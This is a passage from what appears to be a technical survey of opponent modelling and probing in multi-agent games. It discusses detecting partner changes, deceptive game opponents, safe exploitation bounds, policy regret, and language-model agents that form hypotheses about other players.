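A peer can also change for reasons unrelated to the ego agent, such as when one partner leaves and another takes over. Ma and colleagues tested PACE on this in their walled kitchen. In each ten-episode match, a new partner replaced the old one after the fifth episode, without any signal to the agent.

PACE's encoder averages over all the episodes in its record, so after one episode with the new partner, five sixths of the average would still describe the old one. Ma and colleagues therefore added a rule that clears the record when performance drops. If Rᵢ is the result of episode i, the agent starts afresh when

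Rᵢ < 0.8 × (best result so far) + 0.2 × (worst result so far).

With this rule, PACE succeeded in 43.5% of episodes, down from 55.3% with fixed partners. The two baselines in this test, Generalist and LIAMX, stayed at about 12%. If PACE did as well as usual with the first partner, its success rate with the second was about 32%. Some loss is unavoidable, because the agent can't notice the change until it has finished an episode with the new partner.

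The rule can also make two kinds of mistake. Suppose an episode counts as 1 if the team delivers the right dish and 0 if it doesn't. The rule then clears the record after any failure that follows a success, even if the partner is the same and just made a few random moves. This false alarm forces the agent to identify its partner again. If the agent never succeeds with the first partner, its results can't fall when the partner changes, so the rule doesn't detect the change and the agent keeps an outdated record. Ma and colleagues show that PACE's success rate recovered after the change of partner, but they don't report how often the rule made either mistake.

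False alarms would be far more common in Kuhn poker, where luck affects every hand. Once the agent has won 2 chips in one hand and lost 2 in another, the threshold is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 chips, so the agent would clear its record after every hand except a 2-chip win. The rule could also miss changes that don't lower the reward. For example, an ego agent that never bets earns the same amount however often its peer calls with the Queen. If the peer stopped calling, the agent's winnings wouldn't drop, so it would miss the chance to bluff.

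Averaging over more episodes reduces false alarms but delays detection. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes DriftER, an algorithm that monitors its model's prediction errors. DriftER detects changes of strategy with high probability if the opponent keeps the same strategy long enough for the agent to learn a model of it. BPR+, also in the survey, stores the models it has learned in case the opponent returns to an old strategy. In *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018), detection became less accurate when the opponent switched more often, because it could switch again before the agent had adjusted to the last change.

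### Peers that mislead a prober

An opponent that knows it is being studied can choose its moves to influence what the observer concludes. An agent that explores for a set period and then stops learning, like the two-phase player in Hoehn and colleagues' experiments, is especially easy to mislead.

Suppose player 1 in Kuhn poker explores for 50 hands with the balanced policy, which bets every Jack, calls with every Queen and bets half of its Kings. The peer folds every Queen to a bet and bluffs with every Jack (η = 0, ξ = 1), so player 1 wins 0.25 chips a hand, or 12.5 in total. Player 1 then concludes that it should bluff with every Jack, call with every Queen and pass with every King, and does so for the remaining 150 hands. But the peer now calls with every Queen and never bluffs, and player 1 loses half a chip a hand, or 75 chips. Over the whole match it loses 62.5 chips, compared with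 about 11 if it had played an equilibrium policy throughout.

An agent that kept learning would eventually notice that its peer's policy had changed, but if it assumed the policy was fixed, it would give the old evidence too much weight. For example, if the agent believes its peer calls with the Queen either 10% or 90% of the time, each call it observes cancels exactly one fold. A peer that had folded ten Queens could then call ten bluffs before the agent stopped bluffing.

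### Limiting the losses

A cautious agent can limit how much a wrong belief may cost. Wang, Boularias and colleagues (2011), in *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling*, replace the single best estimate of the opponent's strategy with the set of all strategies reasonably consistent with the evidence. After N observations, the set contains every strategy y for which

D(p̂ ‖ y) ≤ [(A − 1)·ln(N + 1) − ln δ] / N.

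Here p̂ gives the observed frequencies of the opponent's moves, A is the number of actions, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the opponent's strategy is fixed, the set contains it with probability at least 1 − δ. The agent plays the strategy with the best worst-case payoff over this set. As the set shrinks, the agent's play moves from the equilibrium towards the best response.

This caution delays exploitation. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 60% of the time and the other two moves 20% each, and its observed frequencies match these exactly. With δ = 0.05, the set still includes uniformly random play until about round 80. Nobody can win on average against random play, so until then the agent can't guarantee a positive average score, even though the best response to the opponent's actual strategy would win 0.4 points a round on average.

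Wang and colleagues also handle sudden changes in the opponent's strategy. Their agent compares each new batch of 256 moves with the earlier ones, and if any move's frequency has changed significantly, it discards the record and returns to the equilibrium strategy. In one experiment, the opponent played rock 80% of the time for 1,000 rounds, then switched to scissors 80% of the time. An agent that always played paper would go from winning 0.7 points a round to losing 0.7. The agent recovered faster with the test than without it, but a change can go undetected for an entire batch. If an opponent switched strategies on purpose, the guarantee would not apply during that time.

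Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Best of Both Worlds*, provide a stronger guarantee that holds whatever the opponent does. It applies to symmetric zero-sum games, where both players have the same options and an equilibrium strategy loses nothing on average. Their agent's expected loss over the whole match is at most a constant, however long the match is. Its winnings still grow in proportion to the number of rounds against an opponent who can be beaten consistently and whose moves don't depend on the agent's.

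The agent mixes the equilibrium strategy with one that it is learning. At first it uses the learned strategy only a fraction 1/R of the time. It doubles this fraction whenever it estimates that the equilibrium strategy has fallen more than 2R points behind the best alternative since the last doubling. In the simplest case, with payoffs between 0 and 1,

R = (1/δ)·√(2T·ln A),

where T is the number of rounds, A is the number of actions, and δ is now the smallest probability that the equilibrium gives to any action.

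The doubling keeps the total loss small because the agent's earlier gains offset its later, larger risks. The agent can lose at most 1 point relative to the equilibrium strategy in the first phase, 2 in the second, 4 in the third and so on. It leaves a phase only once it has gained at least as much as it could have lost there. By the start of the fourth phase, it has gained at least 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 points and can lose at most 8 in that phase, so it can lose at most 1 overall. These limits apply to averages over the agent's and opponent's random choices, so the agent can lose more in an unlucky match.

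In a short match, this version of the method hardly exploits anyone. For 200 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, R is about 63, so the agent initially plays the learned strategy 1.6% of the time. It doubles that fraction only if the equilibrium strategy falls 126 points behind. Even against an opponent that always plays rock, the equilibrium strategy falls behind by half a point a round, or 100 points over the match, so the agent would probably never double the fraction.

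The guarantee also requires the equilibrium strategy to sometimes use every action. Otherwise the agent would have to take a risk to learn about an action that the equilibrium never uses. Müller and colleagues can drop this requirement by having the agent ignore such actions, but the agent may then miss a profitable response.

### Probes with a guaranteed minimum

*Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (Guo, 2026) applies a similar limit to the probes themselves. A fold hides the peer's card, so after a bet the peer shows a Queen only when it calls. An agent that estimated the calling rate only from those hands would conclude that the peer never folds the Queen.

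Guo's method corrects this by estimating how often the peer folded each card, without needing to see the folded cards. If the ego agent bets the King 600 times, the peer should hold the Queen in about 300 of those hands. If the peer calls and shows the Queen in 30 of them, it must have folded the other 270 or so, which means it calls with the Queen about 10% of the time.

Every probe must also have a worst-case average payoff of at least v − ρ, where v is the payoff that a safe policy guarantees and ρ is the extra loss per hand that the agent is willing to risk. Guo defines the "safe observation capacity" of a situation as the greatest weight that the ego agent's choices and the deal can put on reaching it within this limit. As ρ increases, the capacity rises in straight segments, each no steeper than the one before.

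In Kuhn poker, the target situation is player 1 betting when the peer holds the Queen. With ρ = 0, player 1 can reach it in at most 2/9 of hands, by playing the equilibrium policy with γ = 1. Each extra 0.01 chips of risk raises that share by half a percentage point, until it reaches a third of hands at ρ = 2/9 of a chip, where player 1 bets with every Jack and every King.

The limit holds against any opponent, including one that adapts or tries to mislead the agent, because it doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs. With ρ = 0.05, player 1 would lose at most 21 chips on average over 200 hands, compared with 62.5 in the example above. The agent's conclusions from its probes are less reliable, because Guo's method assumes a fixed opponent when it combines evidence from different hands. An opponent can start calling more with weak hands and less with strong ones without changing the overall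 frequencies of its visible actions, so the agent wouldn't notice the change unless it saw the cards. In Guo's experiments against an opponent that folded too often, active probing raised the guaranteed gain from 0.485 to 0.692, but with a budget of a million hands.

A worst-case limit works well in zero-sum games, where the equilibrium payoff is a sensible minimum. It does little to protect cooperation, because in the Prisoner's Dilemma its minimum is only the one point per round that each player gets when both defect.

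### Regret when the peer would have reacted

Whether a probe was a mistake depends on how the peer would have behaved without it. External regret, the usual measure in online learning, does not account for this, because it compares the agent's total reward with what the best fixed action would have earned against the moves the peer actually made. Policy regret instead compares the total with what the best fixed policy would have earned if the agent had used it from the start and the peer had reacted to it.

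The two measures lead to opposite conclusions about a 100-round match against grim trigger. This table compares the agent only with always cooperating and always defecting.

| Ego agent | Points | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| Always defects | 104 | 0 | 196 |

Judged by external regret, the cooperator should have defected in every round, because its peer always cooperated. This calculation leaves out the punishment that defection would have provoked.

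No agent can guarantee low policy regret if its peer might be grim trigger or an unconditional cooperator. If the agent first defects in round t, it earns 2(t − 1) points less than the best policy against the unconditional cooperator and 2(N − t) less than the best policy against grim trigger. These shortfalls add up to 2(N − 1), so at least one of them is N − 1 or more. In a 100-round match, the agent may therefore fall 99 points short no matter when it first defects.

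*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) considers a peer with limited memory. The game can have hidden states, and the peer's policy in each episode depends on the ego agent's last m policies. If the ego agent keeps the same policy for m episodes, the peer's reaction stops changing, so a useful probe of such a peer has to last several episodes.

Arora's algorithm divides the match into periods. At the start of each period, it picks the model of the game and the peer that has the highest achievable reward among those that fit the data, and plays the best policy for that model. It continues until the data contradict the model or the period reaches its maximum length, which doubles each time. Because it changes policy rarely, it loses little reward while the peer adjusts. Its policy regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes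 T, so the average regret per episode roughly halves when the match becomes four times as long. Arora also proves that no algorithm can improve on this growth with T in general.

The result also assumes that short sequences of observations reveal differences between possible versions of the game, and that a small change in the ego agent's policy changes the peer's reaction only slightly. Grim trigger doesn't qualify, because it reacts abruptly and never forgets. For CMLeS, grim trigger's memory counted as short because it could rely on remembering its own last defection. That doesn't make its memory short here, because memory means memory of the ego agent's policies.

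Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, compare the agent with a more demanding alternative. Their measure, repeated policy regret, is

J(π, ψ) − min_π̂ J(π̂, ψ),

where J is the agent's expected total loss, π is its actual sequence of strategies, ψ is the peers' sequence of strategies, and π̂ is the alternative. The peers keep the same rules for responding to past play, but their moves change because the history does. The alternative can also respond to history and change gradually over time, whereas an earlier version of policy regret for games, from 2018, allowed only a single fixed action.

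In Liu and colleagues' version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 0.6 and mutual defection gives each 0.2. If both players minimise external regret, they end up defecting. Two tit-for-tat players keep receiving 0.6 each. Their external regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, but their average repeated policy regret falls towards zero. In experiments with Stag Hunt, another game in which players benefit from coordinating, minimising repeated policy regret could lead to more cooperative outcomes.

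Liu and colleagues prove that low repeated policy regret is impossible if the peers can remember everything. Limiting how many rounds they remember isn't enough, because players can carry information forward through their own moves, as grim trigger does. Their main condition instead requires the influence of past events to fade exponentially. Under this condition, any action that a peer might take after one history must remain possible after every other, which rules out both grim trigger and strict tit-for-tat. For two players, one of their efficient algorithms requires the peer to react even less to history. For example, a peer that cooperates half the time after one history must cooperate between 44% and 56% of the time after any other.

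Their efficient algorithms also use the peers' strategies from the round just played to make updates, including how the peers would have responded to histories that didn't occur. An agent that has to discover those responses by probing would still face the choice in the grim trigger example.

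## Peers unlike those the agent was prepared for

An agent that trains on a pool of peers learns which observations tell those peers apart. A peer from outside the pool may differ from all of them in a way the agent never had reason to check.

The Kuhn poker pool in the earlier example has two types of peer. The first bluffs with the Jack 80% of the time and calls with the Queen 10% of the time, while the second bluffs 20% of the time and calls 50% of the time. The agent can infer a peer's calling rate from its bluffing rate, so it never has to test the calling rate separately.

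Suppose the agent meets a peer that bluffs 80% of the time and calls 50% of the time. If it applies Bayes' rule to the two types it knows, it starts by bluffing with every Jack, the best reply to an even mixture of them. The peer calls far more often than the first type would, but its bluffing fits that type perfectly. It decides whether to bluff in a third of hands and whether to call with the Queen in only a sixth, so the evidence increasingly favours the first type as the match goes on. The agent keeps bluffing and wins 0.017 chips a hand, when it could win 0.100 by never betting. It sees many calls that contradict its model, but neither type it knows explains both the calls and the bluffing.

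A neural network doesn't apply Bayes' rule exactly, so it might react to the unexpected calls. But no peer in training would have produced such a record, so training gives little assurance that the network would react sensibly.

### Fewer recipes, and human partners

Ma and colleagues measured how much PACE depends on its training pool in the walled kitchen. They kept the pool at 18 partners but reduced the number of recipes those partners preferred. The nine test partners stayed the same, with preferences drawn from all nine recipes. The last column below shows the highest success rate an agent could reach if it failed with every recipe missing from training, assuming one test partner per recipe.

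| Recipes in training | Success rate | Limit without new recipes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 ± 0.012 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.392 ± 0.019 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 0.486 ± 0.017 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 0.553 ± 0.029 | 1.00 |

Every result is below the limit, so these agents may never have succeeded with a partner whose recipe was new to them. The agent trained on two recipes may have done very well with the partners it was prepared for, since 0.193 is 87% of its limit. The experiment therefore shows that the training partners have to cover the preferences the agent will meet, and that having many similar partners does not make up for missing preferences.

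It doesn't show that probing is the step that fails. An agent that has never had a partner who wanted a potato dish may not know how to recognise that preference, but it has also had little reason to learn to cook the dish. It might fail even if someone told it the partner's favourite recipe.

PACE's main results also provide little evidence about peers with unfamiliar preferences. In the kitchen, the test partners differed from the training partners only in how they moved. In Kuhn poker, the test opponents came from the same (η, ξ) square as the training opponents. In the chase game, the prey followed new paths, but the ego agent still had to work out which prey its partner was ignoring.

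Ma and colleagues also paired PACE and LIAMX with 10 people in the kitchen, for a total of 54 trials of five episodes each. PACE succeeded in 50.4% of episodes and LIAMX in 7.4%, close to their results with scripted partners (55.3% and 9.9%). This is decent evidence that PACE can cope with human movement and timing, which its scripted partners imitate only crudely. But the kitchen and recipes were the same as in training, and the paper doesn't report how participants decided what to serve. If each person stuck to one of the nine recipes, the agent still had to identify a recipe it knew from training, but from less regular behavior. A person who changed their mind, or who would accept several dishes, would be a harder test.

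### AlphaExploitem and its record of past hands

Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, tested a poker agent on opponents that it never met in training. The agent has separate inputs for its cards, the betting in the current hand and the record of earlier hands against the same opponent. A hierarchical transformer reads that record in two stages:

1. The first stage reads each finished hand, including every action and every card the agent saw, and compresses it into one vector.
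2. The second stage compares these vectors with one another and combines them into a single summary of the match so far.

The agent learns which features of past hands matter, whereas many earlier poker programs relied on statistics their designers chose. It trains with PPO against three groups of opponents: the strongest past versions of itself, other past versions, and scripted players with obvious weaknesses, such as one that always folds. The training reward is the chips the agent wins, with no bonus for identifying the opponent.

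Murgoci and colleagues used Kuhn poker and Leduc Hold'em, a somewhat larger game with six cards and two rounds of betting, with a shared card dealt between the rounds. The table gives average winnings in chips per hand. "Familiar" opponents are the scripted players from training, and "new" ones are scripted players used only in the test.

| | Kuhn, familiar | Kuhn, new | Leduc, familiar | Leduc, new |
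|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to each opponent | 0.41 | 0.20 | 1.53 | 1.92 |
| AlphaExploitem | 0.38 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| AlphaExploitem with its record hidden | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Equilibrium policy | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.53 |

AlphaExploitem clearly generalises to new opponents, winning more than twice as much from them as the equilibrium policy did in both Leduc and Kuhn poker, but it loses some of its advantage. Its share of what a best response would have won fell from 72% against familiar opponents to 60% against new ones in Leduc, and from 94% to about half in Kuhn. Murgoci and colleagues conclude instead that the agent exploits new opponents as well as familiar ones. It did win slightly more from the new opponents in Leduc, but they also played worse, so there was more to win.

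Most of the new opponents are also similar to the training ones. Murgoci and colleagues describe those in Leduc as new combinations or variations of the training styles. For instance, one training opponent raises 95% of the time, and one new opponent raises 75% of the time. A few differ more, such as a player that bets hard when it has no pair and mostly holds back when it has one. Against that player too, AlphaExploitem did better than the comparison agents, which had no access to past hands.

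Hiding the record roughly halved the agent's winnings in Leduc and cut them by about three quarters in Kuhn poker. This shows that the agent adapts to its opponent, but not that it probes, because an agent that never gave up a chip for information would also do worse without its memory. To detect probing, one would have to check whether, early in a match, AlphaExploitem makes losing moves that it later avoids, and whether those moves improve its later play. Murgoci and colleagues don't report such a test.

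The agent may have had little need to probe these opponents. Many of them make blunders such as folding a King, so its ordinary bets could reveal their habits, as in Ganzfried's experiments.

### Hypotheses in words

A language model can write down a guess about its opponent that nobody put on a list. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built an agent around this ability. After each encounter, the agent does the following:

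1. It gives a language model the record of play and asks for a hypothesis about the other player's strategy, in ordinary language. The prompt also contains the best earlier hypotheses, so the model can refine them.
2. It asks the model what the other player would do next under each of the five best hypotheses.
3. It compares those predictions with what the player does and updates each hypothesis's value V by the rule V ← V + 0.3(r − V), where r is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one.
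4. It plans its play around a hypothesis once that hypothesis's value passes 0.7. If none has, it uses the latest guess.

A method with a fixed list, such as Bayesian Best Response, can only shift its belief among the candidates it started with. In the Kuhn example above, the agent could never conclude that its peer bluffs often and also calls half the time. A language model could generate that hypothesis from the observed calls, and it would soon predict better than either of the old ones. However, the model may never propose the right hypothesis, while a complete list contains it from the start.

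Cross and colleagues tested the Hypothetical Minds agent in games where players walk around a map and see only a 5 × 5 window. In one game, each player collects resources that stand for rock, paper and scissors, then challenges the other. The opponent's strategy and collected resources are hidden. Against an opponent that stuck to one randomly chosen move, Hypothetical Minds averaged 50.8 points. The next best language-model agent averaged 21.0, and two agents trained by reinforcement learning scored about zero or below. Against an opponent that always countered the agent's previous move, Hypothetical Minds led by only 23.2 to 21.1, well within the margin of error. In another game, set in a shared kitchen, it led by 628 to 403 with a skilled partner but by only 427 to 398 with an unhelpful one, where there was less to gain from understanding the partner.

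Cross and colleagues call the period before the agent settles on a hypothesis an information-gathering phase, but the agent's near-zero or negative rewards in this period come from acting on wrong guesses. Its scoring rule gives hypotheses credit for correct predictions but does not reward the agent for choosing moves that would distinguish between two hypotheses.

### Thinking of the right pattern

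*Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (Cross, Brockbank and colleagues, 2025) used the same agent to find out which step is hardest. The agent played 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against each of seven bots. The players saw every move, and only the bot's rule was hidden. Each bot followed its rule 90% of the time.

People won 58–66% of rounds against the four bots with the simplest rules, such as playing whatever would beat the bot's own last move. They won about 40% against two bots whose rule depended on the last result, and 34%, no better than chance, against the most complicated bot. Hypothetical Minds won 74–77% against most of the simple bots and had similar trouble with the complicated ones. When given a description of the bot's strategy, it won more than 80% of rounds against six of the seven. It also did well when it could pick the true strategy from a larger set.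 Asking the model for more guesses didn't help, because it kept proposing the same kinds of pattern.

A fixed list of strategies has an advantage if it includes the peer's actual strategy, because this agent could recognise the right strategy much more easily than it could generate it.

The scoring rule may have added to the difficulty. A single wrong prediction lowers even a perfect value of 1 to 0.4, below the 0.7 threshold. Since the bots broke their own rules about one time in ten, a correct hypothesis would regularly fall below the threshold, and the agent would act on a new guess until the old one had made two more correct predictions. PACE's rule for clearing its record has the same weakness.

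More capable models have less trouble finding the pattern. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, matched four language models against 15 such bots under nearly the same conditions as the human players. The strongest models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro, won more often and beat more complex bots than people did, without any added component for managing hypotheses. The researchers then searched for short computer programs that reproduced each player's choices. The best program for Gemini kept a more detailed model of the opponent than the best one for humans, although a program can predict choices without working the way the player does.

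*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) tested language models against 240 classical strategies in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models detected a change in an opponent's strategy within a few rounds but were worse than humans at adapting to changes in the environment.

### From a belief to a good move

A model may have an accurate idea of its opponent and still not use it well. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied three open-weight models in several games, including repeated two-action games against an opponent with a hidden fixed strategy. They trained linear predictors to estimate the opponent's strategy from the models' internal activity. These estimates were usually more accurate than the answers the models gave when asked about the opponent's strategy. But the estimates were influenced too much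 by the first and latest rounds, and in long matches they drifted away from the Bayesian estimate. If the models had played the best response to the decoded estimates, they would have earned more in about 95% of games. Putting the estimates into the prompt didn't consistently raise the models' payoffs.

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, found nearly the opposite with GPT-5.4. In their game, a seeker tries to match the other player's choice and a hider tries to avoid matching it. Both see all past choices, but the opponent's method of learning is hidden. When Xie and colleagues told GPT-5.4 what the opponent currently believed, it chose the best action 96.3% of the time, up from 66.7%. Without that help, its estimates of the opponent's belief had a mean squared error of 0.027, about twice the 0.013 it would have had by always answering 50%.

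The two studies tested different abilities, which may explain the disagreement. The opponents in Sobotka and colleagues' study never changed, so a rough count of past moves predicted the next one well. In Xie and colleagues' study, the model and its opponents were learning about each other at the same time. Another possible reason is that GPT-5.4 is much more capable than the open-weight models.

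Xie and colleagues also tested a smaller model on an opponent from outside its training pool. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on recorded games against six kinds of scripted opponent. Against one of these, its score as hider improved from −14.4 to −1.2 points per 50-round match. When the trained model played GPT-5.4, it scored −14.7 as hider and 1.9 as seeker. The low hider score could mean that its skill didn't transfer or that GPT-5.4 is a stronger opponent.

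### A list of personas

*EpiAgent* (2026) returns to a fixed list of opponent types. In its version of Kuhn poker, a match has five rounds and each player has one of four hidden personas with different betting styles. A second game, in which two players bargain over a price, has three personas. The agent is a small language model that alternates between two kinds of training. One rewards it for naming a persona that makes the opponent's next move likely, and the other rewards it for its payoff and for keeping its actions varied. The variety helps it find a good policy during training, but the reward doesn't depend on what an action might reveal about the opponent.

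The following average rewards come from one trained model, which received a random persona, its own guess at the persona, or the true persona. The opponent was always the same simpler language-model agent.

| Belief about the opponent | Poker, role 1 | Poker, role 2 | Bargaining, role 1 | Bargaining, role 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.049 | 0.091 | 0.009 | 0.406 |
| The agent's own guess | 0.181 | 0.172 | 0.160 | 0.429 |
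| True persona | 0.232 | 0.195 | 0.197 | 0.506 |

In three of the four cases, guessing the opponent's persona gave the agent 70–80% of the gain it would have got from knowing it. In poker, perfect knowledge would have raised its reward by at most another 0.05, so probing for the persona couldn't have gained this agent more than that unless it also learned to use the answer better. All the opponents had personas from the list, so the experiment doesn't test how the agent does against any other style.

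Other language-model agents use fixed lists similarly. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), a model picks the opponent's strategy from a list, and the program then simulates play against that strategy to choose a move. *Strategy-Augmented Planning for Large Language Models via Opponent Exploitation* (2025) maps the opponent's play to a point in a predefined space of strategies.

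### Do these agents probe?

None of these language-model agents has an objective that rewards finding out about the opponent, and most of the games give them little reason to do so. In Sobotka and colleagues' two-action games, the opponent ignores the agent's actions and the agent sees every move, so all actions are equally informative. In rock-paper-scissors, a player must vary its moves to see how a bot responds to each one, but it would do that in ordinary play anyway.

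Proposing hypotheses freely wouldn't get an agent out of the greedy trap in Kuhn poker. A language model could propose both that its peer folds Queens too often and that the peer calls with them too often. As long as the agent never bets, both hypotheses predict the same observations and receive the same score.

The agent would also have to work out which move could tell the hypotheses apart. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) includes a prompt for this kind of task, in which a model estimates how many bits of information each possible action would bring. The paper uses the prompt in an unfamiliar environment, but the same estimate for a peer's strategy would favor the bet. The estimate would still depend on the hypotheses the model had thought of. If both suggestions about the Queen were missing, a bet would seem to reveal nothing.
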